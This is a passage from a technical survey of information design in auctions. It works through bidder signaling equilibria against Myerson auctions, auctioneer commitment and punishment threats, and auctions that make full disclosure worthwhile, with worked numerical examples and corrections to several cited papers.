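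The equivalence holds on average over a bidder's values. In the actual auction, a winner still pays the lowest value he could have reported and won, which usually differs from ψ(v). But the equivalence turns a choice among probability distributions into a choice of bids, with the restriction that a bidder cannot bid less than φ(v). Staying silent corresponds to bidding φ(v), or staying out when φ(v) is negative, and a virtually identical scheme can only raise bids from there.

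The restriction distinguishes these bidders from ones who can fake the distribution of their bids. Bidders who can fake their distributions face no such floor, and their game against a Myerson auction is equivalent to a first-price auction, as *How to manipulate truthful prior-dependent mechanisms?* (2016) and the survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) both explain.

### The equilibrium with two bidders

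In an ordinary first-price auction between two such bidders, each bids b(v), the average of his rival's value given that it is below v. The equilibrium that Shen and colleagues find uses this bid wherever the floor allows it:

$$\psi(v)=\max\{\,b(v),\ \varphi(v)\,\}.$$

To see why it is an equilibrium, fix the rival's scheme and take a bidder with value v. His profit from a virtual value Φ is

$$G_v(\Phi)=y(\Phi)\,(v-\Phi).$$

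An arbitrary scheme may give a bidder with value v different virtual values after different signals. His expected profit is then the average of G over these virtual values, and the virtual values themselves must average at least φ(v).

For low values, b(v) is above φ(v). The rival bids at least as much as he would in the ordinary first-price auction, and exactly as much at low values. So b(v) is still the best bid, and no mixture of virtual values does better than always having the best one.

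For high values, b(v) is below φ(v), so the bidder would like a lower virtual value than he can have on average. He can't get around this by having a low one after some signals and a high one after others. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function (one whose graph never dips below the straight line joining two of its points) is at most the function's value at the average. Since G is concave in the relevant range and falls beyond φ(v), his profit is at most G at φ(v). The virtually identical scheme reaches this bound at every value.

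Suppose there are two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1. A bidder with value 0.9 would like a virtual value of 1/3, because he would then win two times in three and keep 0.57 when he wins. But his virtual values have to average at least 0.8. If he has 0.8 every time, he wins with probability 0.9 and keeps 0.1 when he wins, for an expected profit of 0.09. If he has 0.7 half the time and 0.9 half the time, his expected profit is 0.17 in the first case and zero in the second, or 0.085 on average.

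The theorem requires F and φ to be twice differentiable, the density never to rise, and φ to be convex. These conditions make G concave where the proof needs it and ensure that b and φ cross only once, at a cutoff s. The theorem also requires f(v)(v − b(v)) + F(v) to be increasing, which makes the scheme feasible. This last condition matters only up to s, because no signals start above s.

### Two bidders with uniform values

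With uniform values, b(v) is v/2 and φ(v) is 2v − 1, and the two are equal at 2/3. So ψ(v) is v/2 up to 2/3 and 2v − 1 above. The feasibility formula gives Pr(t ≤ v) = 3v/2, which reaches 1 at 2/3, so the signals have density 3/2 between 0 and 2/3. After signal t,

$$1-F(v\mid t)=\begin{cases} t^2/v^2 & t\le v<\tfrac23\\[2pt] \tfrac{27}{4}\,t^2\,(1-v) & v\ge \tfrac23 .\end{cases}$$

A bidder can carry out this scheme by drawing three independent uniform random numbers between 0 and the smaller of his value and 2/3, then announcing the largest. The lone buyer's scheme is the same, but with two random numbers and a limit of 1/2. A third draw makes the announcement higher on average, and so more informative about a high value.

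After the announcements, the auctioneer runs a second-price auction in which each bidder's reserve price is the number he announced. A bidder's value is never below his announced number, so the item always goes to the bidder with the higher value. The winner pays his own announced number or his rival's value, whichever is higher.

A bidder's expected profit follows from the first-price formula. With value v he wins with probability v and keeps v − ψ(v), so

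$$\int_0^{2/3} v\cdot\frac v2\,dv+\int_{2/3}^1 v\,(1-v)\,dv=\frac{4}{81}+\frac{7}{162}=\frac{5}{54}.$$

In equilibrium, each bidder's expected payoff is 5/54, compared with 1/12 without signals. The higher of two uniform values averages 2/3, and the item always goes to the bidder with that value, so the auctioneer gets 2/3 − 2 × 5/54 = 13/27, compared with 5/12 without signals. Without signals, the item goes unsold when both values are below 1/2, which lowers expected surplus by 1/12. Signaling recovers this loss, with seven ninths going to the auctioneer and one ninth to each bidder.

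The table compares the equilibrium with some other ways the two bidders could behave.

| What the bidders do | Auctioneer | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| First uses the lone buyer's scheme, second stays silent | 0.417 | 0.146 | 0.083 |
| Both use the lone buyer's scheme | 0.417 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Both use the equilibrium scheme | 0.481 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
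| Both reveal everything | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the best response to a silent rival, which Shen and colleagues also derive. A silent rival has a negative virtual value half the time, so a virtual value of zero already wins half the time, provided the auctioneer sells when she is indifferent. Raising it further costs the bidder more than the extra wins are worth. He therefore chooses ψ(v) = max{0, 2v − 1}, exactly as if he were alone, and earns

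$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac v2\,dv+\int_{1/2}^1 v(1-v)\,dv=\frac{7}{48}.$$

This is 75 percent more than he gets from silence, and it costs neither the rival nor the auctioneer anything.

If both bidders do this, they tie at zero whenever both values are below 1/2. Either can then win all the ties by raising his virtual values slightly, as in the case with two possible values. With continuous values, the bidding stops short of full disclosure, because a bidder who already bids v/2 loses as much from bidding slightly more as he gains from winning more often.

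With two possible values, a fully revealing rival's virtual value is never below the lower value, so a bidder who hides anything can't win with the lower value and earns nothing. With continuous values, such a rival often has a value well below the bidder's. The bidder can then hide some information, still win and make a profit, which averages 1/18 in the uniform case.

Shen and colleagues also find the best scheme for a bidder whose rival has a known value c. The bidder can win only with a value above c, and the scheme gives those values a virtual value of exactly c until the prior virtual value exceeds c. If his own value is uniform between 0 and 1, his expected profit is (1 − c)²/4, twice what he would get without signals.

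### Who gains at which value

Signaling helps bidders on average but hurts those with high values. If a bidder's value v is at most 2/3, the price he pays when he wins is the largest of four uniform draws between 0 and v, three used for his announcement and one that is his rival's value. This price averages 4v/5, so his expected profit is v²/5. If v is above 2/3, his expected profit is v²/2 − 2/15. Without signals, his expected profit would be zero for v up to 1/2 and v²/2 − 1/8 for higher v.

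Bidders with values below about 0.65 gain from the signaling game, and those with higher values lose at most 1/120. High-value bidders often face a reserve above the 1/2 they would face without signaling, because they usually announce a number near the top of the range.

The number a bidder announces sets his reserve, so a bidder who already knew his value would always want to announce a number close to zero. Without commitment, these announcements therefore lose their detail. In Yan's cheap-talk game, where bidders reveal only whether their values are above a threshold, the seller's best threshold is about 0.854 for two bidders with values uniform between 1/2 and 2.

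### More than two bidders

With n bidders, the ordinary first-price bid is the average of the highest rival value, given that it is below v:

$$b(v)=\frac{1}{F(v)^{n-1}}\int_{\underline v}^{v} x\;d\big[F(x)^{n-1}\big].$$

Here F(x)^{n−1} is the chance that all the rivals' values are below x. (The 2019 paper divides by F(v) instead, which is right only for two bidders.) Shen and colleagues again propose ψ(v) = max{b(v), φ(v)}, provided that φ is convex, f(v)(v − b(v)) + F(v) is increasing, and the chance of beating n − 1 silent rivals, F^{n−1}(φ⁻¹(Φ)), is concave in Φ.

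They state that every uniform distribution meets all three conditions, but the concavity condition fails for uniform values once there are three bidders, because the chance is then ((1 + Φ)/2)², which is convex. The equilibrium still holds, because the proof only requires G to be concave for virtual values above φ(s). For values uniform between 0 and 1, G is concave there for any number of bidders.

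In this uniform case, b(v) is (n − 1)v/n and the cutoff is n/(n + 1). Each bidder announces the largest of n + 1 random numbers between 0 and his value, or between 0 and the cutoff if his value exceeds the cutoff. With one bidder, this is the lone buyer's scheme.

| Bidders | Each bidder, silent | Each bidder, equilibrium | Auctioneer, silent | Auctioneer, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
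| 2 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.417 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.048 | 0.531 | 0.605 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.613 | 0.682 |

Bidders with uniformly distributed values gain from the signaling game only if there are at most two of them. With three, each bidder's expected payoff is 37/768, about 16 percent less than the 11/192 he would expect without signaling, and with four the loss is 27 percent. Signaling recovers the surplus that would be lost when the item goes unsold, which happens only if all values are below 1/2. With more bidders this becomes rare, while bidders compete harder to look weak enough to win. No bidder can do better by staying silent, since silence is one of the available schemes and the equilibrium scheme is a best response.

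### Why the payoffs no longer form a triangle

A lone buyer's signaling schemes can reach every point in the payoff triangle. The three limits that form this triangle also apply to two bidders, with the higher of their values replacing the lone buyer's value. For two bidders with uniform values, the corners of the triangle, written as (revenue, joint profit), are (5/12, 0), (5/12, 1/4) and (2/3, 0). Shen and colleagues prove that the bidders' schemes cannot reach (5/12, 0).

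If the bidders earn nothing, any bidder who wins has a virtual value equal to his value. After each signal, a bidder with value v therefore has a virtual value that is either v or too low to win. If his prior virtual value φ(v) is positive, the averaging inequality implies that his virtual value is v with probability at least φ(v)/v. The seller gets nothing from a lone buyer whose virtual value drops to zero, but with two bidders she can still sell to the other if only one bidder's virtual value drops. Her revenue is therefore strictly higher than without signals. In the uniform case it is at least 1/12 + (ln 2)/2, or about 0.430, up from 0.417.

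Conversely, suppose that the seller's revenue stays at 5/12. Then no bidder can change the virtual values of his values above 1/2, because any spread in them would sometimes change who wins and raise her revenue. The bidders therefore jointly earn at least 1/6, as they do when silent. They can earn more by changing the virtual values of values below 1/2, which she would otherwise turn away. If both agreed to give those values virtual values just above zero that rise slightly with v, the bidder with the higher value would always win and their joint profit would come close to 1/4. A lone buyer would choose this corner, but with two bidders, each would want to outbid the other.

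The exact boundary between these two outcomes is unknown. Shen and colleagues simulated pairs of uniform bidders who each mix silence with the zero-profit scheme, and found a curve instead of a straight line. This does not establish their conclusion that the boundary can't be straight. With an equal mix, joint profit is 0.086 and revenue is 0.425, compared with 0.423 on the straight line at the same profit. The curve therefore lies inside the line, and some other pair of schemes might still reach the line or go beyond it.

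Even an intermediary who sees all the values can't always achieve every outcome in the triangle. But Alijani and colleagues show that when bidders have identical regular distributions, the intermediary can ensure the highest bidder always wins while the bidders keep what they earned without signals. A different scheme gives the bidders at least a fixed fraction of the best conceivable joint profit, however many of them there are. The intermediary names the few highest bidders and picks one of them at random as a fallback. The intermediary then uses the scheme for a lone buyer to make the seller willing to sell to the fallback bidder cheaply if an auction among the others doesn't raise enough.

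### What the proof leaves out

The proof rules out profitable deviations only to other schemes with regular posteriors. A bidder might prefer a posterior with lumps or gaps, whose virtual values the auctioneer would have to iron. The proof doesn't cover such schemes because its averaging inequality applies to virtual values before ironing.

For two uniform bidders, this gap can be closed by showing that no scheme of any kind earns a bidder more than 5/54 when the rival uses the equilibrium scheme. Against that scheme, a slightly higher virtual value costs a bidder nothing at values up to 2/3, where v/2 is his best bid. Above 2/3, it costs him (3v − 1)/2 per unit. His profit at each value lies on or below the line with this slope that touches G at ψ(v). Ironing keeps the total virtual value over a stretch of values the same but moves some of it from lower values to higher ones, where it costs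 him at least as much, so it can't help him. The argument works whenever this cost rises with the value, which would have to be checked for each prior.

Shen and colleagues call the equilibrium unique in their conclusion, but their theorems show only that it is an equilibrium. They also leave open the case of bidders with different distributions. The link to first-price auctions still holds in that case, because it doesn't require bidders to have the same distribution. But first-price auctions between such bidders rarely have an equilibrium with an explicit formula, and the bid floor would complicate the problem further.

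Later work has mostly studied different questions. *Bidder-Optimal Information Structures in Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2024) still has several bidders and an optimal auction, but looks for the information about their own values that is best for the bidders. It finds that this information must balance keeping bidders from being excluded against giving the item to the bidder who values it most. *Screening and Segmenting* (2024) also studies signals about buyers' values, but with a single seller who offers goods of different quality, and characterizes the market segments that are best for consumers.

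## What changes when the auctioneer announces the rules first?

When bidders commit to their signaling schemes first, the auctioneer can only choose the best rules for the beliefs their signals give her. If she can commit to rules before they choose their schemes, she can make the terms depend on how much they reveal.

In the running example, a lone buyer's value is 1 or 4 with equal chance. The seller moves first and announces that she will sell at one cent below the buyer's value if his signal reveals it, and otherwise won't sell. If he reveals everything, he always earns a cent. Under his old scheme, he would earn the cent only after "high", a third of the time. Any scheme that sometimes leaves her in doubt earns him less than a cent on average, so he reveals everything. She then earns 2.49 on average, out of a surplus of 2.50. When he moves first, she earns 2 on average and he earns 0.50.

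For this to work, the seller has to see the scheme as well as the signal. Otherwise the bidder could always send the signal that is supposed to prove his value is 1, and pay 0.99 for an item that is often worth 4 to him.

The buyer also has to believe the threat, although refusing to sell after "pooled" would cost the seller money. Asking for 4 whenever a signal leaves her in doubt is a milder threat that deters him just as well. He never profits at that price, and it costs her nothing after "pooled", where she is indifferent between the two prices. But if he reveals his value more often when it is 4, so that after "pooled" she believes it is 1 with probability 0.9, a price of 4 earns her 0.4 on average and a price of 1 earns her 1. She would then want to lower her price to 1, so she still needs to be bound by her announcement.

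### A model with several senders

Gao and Luo (2023), in *Ex-Ante Design of Persuasion Games*, work out what a receiver can achieve with such threats when several senders may fear different outcomes. Each sender has one of finitely many types, independent of the others' types, and his payoff depends on the outcome and his own type. The receiver first announces an outcome, possibly a lottery, for every combination of posteriors. The senders then simultaneously commit to signaling schemes before learning their types. In an auction, the receiver is the auctioneer, and the outcome is who gets the item and who pays what.

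Their opening example is a used car offered at a fixed price. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good car and loses 1 from buying a bad one. The seller wants a sale whatever the car's quality, which he doesn't know, and he decides how precise an independent inspection will be. Suppose the car is good with probability 0.3.

- If the buyer does whatever is best for her after the inspection, she buys when the chance of a good car is at least 1/2. The seller picks an inspection that passes every good car and three in seven bad ones. He sells 60 percent of the time, and her average gain is zero.
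- If she announces that she will buy only a car that the inspection proves to be good, his best choice is an exact inspection. He sells 30 percent of the time and her average gain is 0.3, as much as if she had known the quality all along.

Under a gentler rule, the buyer would buy with a probability equal to her belief that the car is good. Her belief averages 0.3 whatever inspection the seller chooses, so he gains nothing by being vague. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* constructs rules of this kind for several senders, whose states may be correlated, and proves that full disclosure is an equilibrium under every prior. The gentler rule's weakness is that the seller also loses nothing by being vague. If he skipped the inspection, the buyer would buy 30 percent of the time and lose 0.12 on average.

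### Why worst-case punishments are enough

Gao and Luo's first theorem is a counterpart of the revelation principle for senders who choose schemes instead of reports. Any rule the receiver might announce, together with the schemes the senders would choose under it, gives each combination of types a lottery over outcomes. The receiver can change her rule to assign that lottery when she is certain of those types, and keep the rest of the rule unchanged. Senders who fully reveal their types then get the same lottery as before. Any deviation gives a sender something he could have had under the old rule and turned down, so full revelation is an equilibrium.

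In this equilibrium, every sender fully reveals his type, so the outcomes the auctioneer assigns to uncertain beliefs serve only as deterrents. If one sender is vague while the others reveal everything, she knows whom to punish and can choose the outcome with the lowest expected payoff for him, given what she believes about his type.

A sender who deviates never needs more than one vague signal. If he used two, the auctioneer could fit a separate punishment to each. Merging them forces her to use one punishment for both, which can't hurt him more than separate punishments would.

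The problem now reduces to one comparison. Let U(t) be a sender's expected payoff if his type is t and everyone reveals everything, and let u(r, t) be his payoff from outcome r. The receiver can bring about the outcomes she plans exactly when, for every sender and every belief μ about his type,

$$\sum_t \mu(t)\,U(t)\ \geq\ \min_r \sum_t \mu(t)\,u(r,t).$$

If this inequality fails at some belief, the sender can do better than full revelation by inducing that belief with a small probability and revealing his type the rest of the time. If it holds at every belief, no scheme beats full revelation, because the left side, averaged over his posteriors, equals his payoff from full revelation. His own prior doesn't matter, as long as it gives every type some probability.

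The receiver has to check only finitely many beliefs, although infinitely many are possible. The beliefs at which a given outcome is worst for the sender form a convex region with flat sides, like the regions of optimal prices in the price discrimination proof of Bergemann and colleagues. Within a region, both sides of the inequality are linear, so if it fails anywhere there, it also fails at a corner. It can't fail at a corner where she is certain of the type, since no planned outcome is worse for him than the worst outcome. At the remaining corners, two or more outcomes tie as the worst for the sender. These corners depend on his payoffs but not on her plan, so she can compute them once and use them to test any plan.

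### When senders' types disagree about the worst outcome

If one outcome is the worst for a sender whatever his type, the receiver can always threaten him with it. Gao and Luo prove that the receiver can bring about any plan if and only if every sender has such an outcome. For a bidder who can walk away and doesn't care who else wins, that outcome is leaving empty-handed, which is why the one-cent offer works.

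Their example of pollution audits shows what happens otherwise. In the Indian state of Gujarat, firms chose and paid their own auditors, and regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. In the model, a polluting firm gets 1 if it escapes a fine and −1 if it doesn't. A clean firm normally gets 0, but gains slightly from a wrongful fine, say 0.1, for instance through compensation. Suppose half the firms pollute.

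The regulator would like to fine exactly the polluters. With exact audits, a firm's average payoff would be −0.5. A firm could instead pick an audit that always clears it if it is clean and clears it one time in 20 if it pollutes. After clearance, the chance that it pollutes is 1/21. At that belief, the firm gets 1/21 on average whether or not the regulator fines it, so she can't push its payoff any lower. Fining exactly the polluters would give it −1/21 at the same belief. The vaguer audit raises the firm's overall average to −0.45.

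This is the only uncertain belief at which the two outcomes tie, so it is the only one to check. Under the inequality at this belief, polluters must escape the fine at least as often as clean firms. The regulator wants the opposite, so the best she can do is treat all firms alike. If she gains 1 from fining a polluter, loses 1 from missing one and loses c from fining a clean firm, she fines every firm when c is below 2 and none when c is above 2. Gao and Luo offer this as a partial explanation of why uninformative audits persist.

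The explanation depends on clean firms profiting from wrongful fines, which makes audits useless even when the profit is tiny. If they instead lose even slightly from a wrongful fine, a fine is the worst outcome for every firm. The regulator can then threaten to fine any firm whose audit leaves doubt, and in equilibrium she fines exactly the polluters.

### When lotteries help

Gao and Luo claim that, for nearly all preferences, a receiver who can't achieve her ideal plan benefits from lotteries. Under her best feasible plan, some sender must be exactly indifferent about deviating, since otherwise the receiver could gain by mixing in a little of her ideal plan. They argue that a plan without lotteries leaves a sender exactly indifferent only by coincidence.

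The audit example contradicts the claim as stated. Fining every firm involves no lottery, and it stays optimal when payoffs change slightly, because a firm that gets the same outcome whatever it reveals is always indifferent.

Lotteries do help if the regulator has another punishment to threaten. Suppose she can also suspend a firm's licence, which gives a polluter −0.9 and a clean firm −0.1. A fine and a suspension each give a firm that pollutes with probability 2/3 an average of −0.633. Fining exactly the polluters would give this firm −0.667, so it would still prefer a vague audit. But if the regulator lets one polluter in 40 off, the figure rises to −0.633 and exact audits become an equilibrium. She fines 97.5 percent of polluters and no clean firms, and she never has to suspend anyone.

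### Grants and harmful rivals

In Gao and Luo's grant example, an agency decides which researcher to fund, and each researcher chooses what pilot study to run. If every researcher always wants the grant, the agency can deter vague proposals by threatening not to fund them. But a researcher with a weak project may be better off without the grant. Suppose the grant is worth 3 to him if his project is promising and −1 if it is weak, so he is indifferent about getting it when the project is promising with probability 1/4. At that probability, a vague proposal gives him an expected payoff of 0 whether or not the agency funds it. If he reveals the project's quality and the agency funds only promising projects, he expects 3/4, so he has no reason to be vague.

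The general result covers senders who care only whether they get the better of two outcomes, and whose higher types gain more from it. With such senders, the receiver can carry out any plan that gives higher types the better outcome at least as often as lower types. For researchers, these plans include every efficient way of awarding the grant.

In some auctions, losing bidders also care who wins. Gao and Luo mention sports teams competing for a star player and the nuclear weapons that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. The harm a bidder suffers can depend on his type and on the winner, so different types may fear different winners. Even without payments, the receiver can still give the item to the bidder whose winning maximizes total welfare. If one bidder is vague, the receiver allocates the item as if he weren't there. That bidder does at least as well under the efficient allocation,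 because it takes his gains and losses into account.

With payments, the auctioneer can charge each bidder the difference between winning the item and losing it to his rival. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 4, and the loser suffers a harm of 2. The winner pays 6, which is more than the item is worth to him, because he is also paying to keep it from his rival.

Gao and Luo state that only the winner pays. That is true with two bidders, but it can fail with three. Suppose A values the item at 1, B at 5 and C at 4, and A suffers a harm of 3 if B wins but none if C wins. The efficient winner is C. Without A, the item would go to B, so A pays 3 without winning the item.

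### What blocks such threats

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* proves that a single receiver can get her best feasible payoff by punishing any scheme other than the one she wants, if she knows which schemes the sender can use and which action hurts him most. If she demands a scheme he can't use, she ends up punishing him whatever he does. An auctioneer who doesn't know how much a bidder could have revealed may make this mistake.

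Suppose a buyer's value is 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise, and only some buyers can prove their value. The seller doesn't know who can. If nobody had proof, she would charge 1, and the buyer would expect a profit of 0.3. If she still offers that price to buyers who reveal nothing, a buyer with proof can withhold the proof and expect the same 0.3, so she earns 1 from every buyer. If she instead charges 4 to anyone who doesn't reveal everything, she earns an average of almost 1.3 from buyers with proof but only 0.4 from the rest. This is more profitable only if more than two thirds of buyers have proof.

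Under either policy, being able to prove more earns a buyer almost nothing extra. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, find the same pattern in a general model where a sender privately knows which experiments he can run. He can hide some of them but can't invent any. They assume that a more capable sender can run every experiment a less capable one can. The receiver's best policy divides senders into ranges of capability. In some ranges she acts as if she knew what each sender could do, and in the others she promises all of them the same payoff.

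*Managing Persuasion Robustly* goes further and assumes that the receiver knows neither the available schemes nor the sender's bias. She minimizes her worst-case regret, the gap between what she earns and what she could have earned with that knowledge. Her best rule is a quota, which fixes in advance how often she takes each action. For example, a chief executive might dismiss 10 percent of a division whatever its manager's evaluations show. The manager then influences who is dismissed but not how many, and has no reason to distort the evaluations.

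This solution assumes that the manager shares the chief executive's goals apart from a preference for certain headcounts. A bidder's interests differ more from the auctioneer's than that. If the sender's preferences can be anything, the best quota is the one that would be best if he had the least evidence possible. If he may have no evidence, that generally means always taking the action that is best under the prior.

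Harsh terms may also keep bidders away. A buyer who expects to earn a cent won't bid if preparing the bid costs him more than that. The seller can raise the discount to cover such a cost only if she knows about it. Losing the confidentiality that Terstiege and Wasser mention can be one of these costs, since a bidder who reveals a value of 4 today may face a price of 4 in later auctions. This matters most to the repeat bidders who could plausibly commit to a scheme.

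Finally, equal-treatment rules limit what the auctioneer can threaten. Gao and Luo let the receiver's response depend only on her posterior, not on the scheme that produced it. They justify this as a fairness requirement, under which a government with the same belief must act the same way however it reached that belief. The one-cent offer satisfies this requirement, but the requirement hurts the regulator. Without it, she could fine every firm that chooses anything other than an exact audit, whatever the audit finds, which would give such a firm an expected payoff of −0.45. She could then give firms that choose the exact audit the same expected payoff by letting off 5 percent of polluters, and fine the other 95 percent and no clean firms. A stricter rule that required the same price for every buyer would block even the one-cent offer, which charges a buyer with value 4 about four times as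 much as a buyer with value 1.

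## Can an auction make it worthwhile for bidders to reveal all they know?

An auctioneer can punish vague bidders only if it knows how much they could have revealed, and a platform that sells advertising space usually doesn't. Suppose an advertiser shares only whether a web user visited its site in the past week. The platform receives the same yes or no whether the advertiser keeps no other records or logs every click. Wu and colleagues therefore look for auctions in which bidders gain by revealing everything, even though the auctioneer can't tell when they hold something back.

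### How the auctioneer combines bids and signals

An advertiser's type t is what a sale is worth to it, and the state θ determines the chance c(θ) that the user buys. The advertiser can lie about t but can only blur its data about θ. Showing the ad is worth t·c(θ) to the advertiser. An advertiser that earns $50 per sale would pay up to $2.50 to reach a user who buys with probability 5 percent, and up to $0.50 if the probability is 1 percent.

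Events happen in this order:

1. Everyone learns the priors over types and states.
2. The auctioneer commits to a mechanism, which sets the allocation and payments for every combination of bids and posteriors.
3. Each bidder commits to a signaling scheme, which can't be more informative than his own data.
4. An item arrives, such as the chance to show an ad to a particular user. Each bidder learns his type and submits a bid, and his scheme generates a signal from his data.
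5. The auctioneer applies the mechanism.

The states of different bidders may be correlated, so the auctioneer first forms a joint belief about all of them. If g is the joint prior, gᵢ is the prior for bidder i's state and Pr(θᵢ | sᵢ) is the belief that his signal alone would justify, then

$$\Pr(\theta\mid s)\ \propto\ g(\theta)\prod_i \frac{\Pr(\theta_i\mid s_i)}{g_i(\theta_i)}.$$

She starts from the joint prior and scales each state's probability up or down by the same factor as the bidder's own signal did. She then averages each bidder's value over this belief, using the type he reported. In the advertising case, the result is his bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a sale.

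Suppose one advertiser sells running shoes and another sells running watches. Each user has a 50 percent chance of being a likely buyer of each product, and 80 percent of users are likely buyers of both or neither. If the watch seller's signal raises the probability that a user is a likely watch buyer to 60 percent and the shoe seller stays silent, the platform raises the probability that the user is a likely shoe buyer to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56 percent.

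Wu and colleagues also assume that once a bidder has revealed all his data, nothing his rivals know improves the estimate of his value. The formula satisfies this assumption only if a bidder's data fully determine his state or the states are independent. Otherwise, if the shoe seller's complete data put its probability at 80 percent, for example, the watch seller's signal would still move it to about 84 percent. The theorems require the assumption but not this formula.

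The private type makes the problem hard. If bidders had only data to disclose, the auctioneer could give the item to the bidder with the highest expected value and charge him that value. Every bidder would earn zero whatever he revealed, so he would have no reason to hide anything. A bidder with a private type keeps an information rent, and his signal can change its size.

### A reason to stay silent

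Suppose three advertisers compete in a Vickrey auction for one user, who is equally likely to be a runner or a cyclist. Only the first advertiser knows which she is, and it values her at $0.90 either way. The second would pay $1 for a runner and nothing for a cyclist, and the third would pay $1 for a cyclist and nothing for a runner.

If the first advertiser stays silent, the platform estimates both rivals' values at $0.50. The first advertiser wins, pays $0.50 and keeps $0.40. If it reveals what it knows, the platform raises one rival's value to $1, and the first advertiser loses the auction and earns nothing.

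The assumption about each bidder's own data excludes this case, because the second and third advertisers would then know for themselves whether the user is a runner. If they revealed it, the first advertiser would gain nothing by staying silent, since it would lose either way.

With that case excluded, Wu and colleagues can ask for a mechanism that is both incentive and information compatible, meaning that each bidder does best by reporting his true type and revealing all his data if the others do the same. This must hold for every combination of types, so a bidder wouldn't change his mind if he learned his rivals' bids. It has to hold only on average over his own signals, because he chooses his scheme before he sees them. The mechanism must also be individually rational, meaning that no truthful bidder expects a loss after any combination of signals.

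Wu and colleagues also give a revelation principle for this setting. If bidders blur their data in the equilibrium of some auction, the auctioneer can instead ask for the complete data, blur them the same way, and run the original auction. This argument shows that honesty is best on average over the rivals' types. Wu and colleagues conclude that honesty is best for every combination of types, but that stronger claim doesn't follow from an equilibrium in which bidders know only the distribution of one another's types.

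### Running a known auction on expected values

The first of the two constructions applies an existing auction to the bidders' expected values. The auctioneer computes each expected value from the bids and signals, then allocates the item and sets payments as if these values were ordinary bids.

A Vickrey auction makes it worthwhile for bidders to reveal all they know. Suppose the advertiser that earns $50 per sale knows whether the user's chance of buying is 1 or 5 percent, which are equally likely. Its value is then $0.50 or $2.50, and $1.50 on average. Suppose also that the highest rival value is $1.00.

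- If it reveals nothing, it always wins, pays $1.00 and earns $0.50 on average.
- If it reveals everything, it wins only when its value is $2.50, pays $1.00, and earns $1.50 half the time, or $0.75 on average.

Revealing its data lets the advertiser avoid paying for users who are worth less to it than the price. If the highest rival value were $2.00, the advertiser would never win by revealing nothing, but it would earn $0.25 on average by revealing everything.

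The argument extends beyond Vickrey auctions. Hold the rivals' values fixed, and let x(v′) be the chance that a bidder wins when he reports v′ and p(v′) what he then pays on average. In an incentive compatible auction, the profit of a truthful bidder with value v is

$$u(v)=\max_{v'}\ \big[\,x(v')\,v-p(v')\,\big].$$

A bidder's profit u(v) is convex because it is a maximum of straight lines in the bidder's value v, so by Blackwell's theorem no signaling scheme gives a higher average profit than full disclosure. In the Vickrey auction, u(v) is zero until v reaches the highest rival value, then rises one for one with v.

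A bidder also gains nothing by blurring his data and lying about his type at the same time. After any signal, the auction treats his expected value as an ordinary value, so he does best to report his type honestly. When he does, convexity makes full disclosure at least as good as blurring.

Wu and colleagues call an auction proper if the truthful bidder's profit is convex in his value. They prove that the expected-value construction is truthful exactly when the underlying auction is proper, incentive compatible and individually rational. If an auction's rules are fixed, incentive compatibility implies that it is proper.

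The Vickrey version also maximizes welfare, in the sense that the item always goes to the bidder with the highest expected value given everything the bidders know. No auction could do better, because nobody observes the state.

But it doesn't maximize revenue, and disclosure can lower revenue. In the example with a rival value of $1.00, the platform earns $1.00 if the advertiser is silent. If the advertiser reveals everything, the rival wins half the time and pays $0.50, so the platform earns $0.75 on average. An auctioneer who wants to maximize revenue would rather build on a Myerson auction.

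### Why this fails for the Myerson auction

The rules of a Myerson auction depend on the auctioneer's beliefs, so a signal changes both a bidder's expected value and the prices he faces. His profit may therefore no longer be convex.

Suppose a bidder faces a rival whose value the auctioneer knows to be 1. The bidder's type is low or high with equal probability, and the state is A or B with equal probability. If his type is low, his value is 4 in both states. If his type is high, his value is 4.5 in state A and 8 in state B. He knows the state and can reveal it or stay silent.

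| What the auctioneer learns | Value, low type | Value, high type | Virtual value, low type | Outcome | Bidder's profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State is A | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Bidder always wins and pays 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| State is B | 4 | 8 | 0 | High type wins and pays 8; otherwise rival pays 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Nothing | 4 | 6.25 | 1.75 | Bidder always wins and pays 4 | 1.125 | 4 |

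On average, the bidder earns 0.125 if he reveals the state and 1.125 if he stays silent. In state B, the gap between the two types' values is so wide that the auctioneer prefers to turn the low type away and charge the high type his full value. If she doesn't know the state, the gap she expects is smaller, and she sells to both types at 4. The bidder therefore stays silent, and she earns 4 instead of the 4.25 she would earn if he revealed the state.

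Wu and colleagues make the same point with an example in which the bidder's type t has density 2/t³ above 1, his value is t in one state and t² in the other, and his rival's virtual value is always 1. The bidder's expected profit is 1/4 if he reveals and infinite if he stays silent, because very high types are common enough. Wu and colleagues mistakenly report profits of about 0.01 and 0.065, but they are right that the bidder prefers silence.

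They also state that the problem disappears if all bidders have the same value function and the same distributions of types and states, because the Myerson auction on expected values then becomes a Vickrey auction with one common reserve price. This holds before the signals arrive, but two bidders who start out alike differ once the signals put one's chance of a sale at 3 percent and the other's at 1 percent. The auctioneer then gives them different reserve prices and ranks them by virtual value.

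Whether they still reveal everything depends on the distribution of types. In the advertising case, a bidder's virtual value is c·φ(t), where φ(t) is the virtual value of his type alone. If the highest rival virtual value is K, the lowest type that wins satisfies φ(t) = K/c, and a winner pays

$$c\,\varphi^{-1}(K/c).$$

For types uniform between 0 and 1, this price is (K + c)/2, which is linear in c, so hiding c can't lower it on average and full disclosure remains best. Now suppose K is 1 and the chance that a type exceeds t is e^(−t²), for which φ(t) = t − 1/(2t). A bidder then pays 1.37 if c is 1 and 2.68 if c is 3. If the two values are equally likely and he reveals c, he pays 2.02 on average. If he stays silent, the auctioneer uses the average c of 2 and he pays 2.00. A bidder with a type above 1.37 wins in every case, so he prefers to stay silent.

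### Averaging the outcomes

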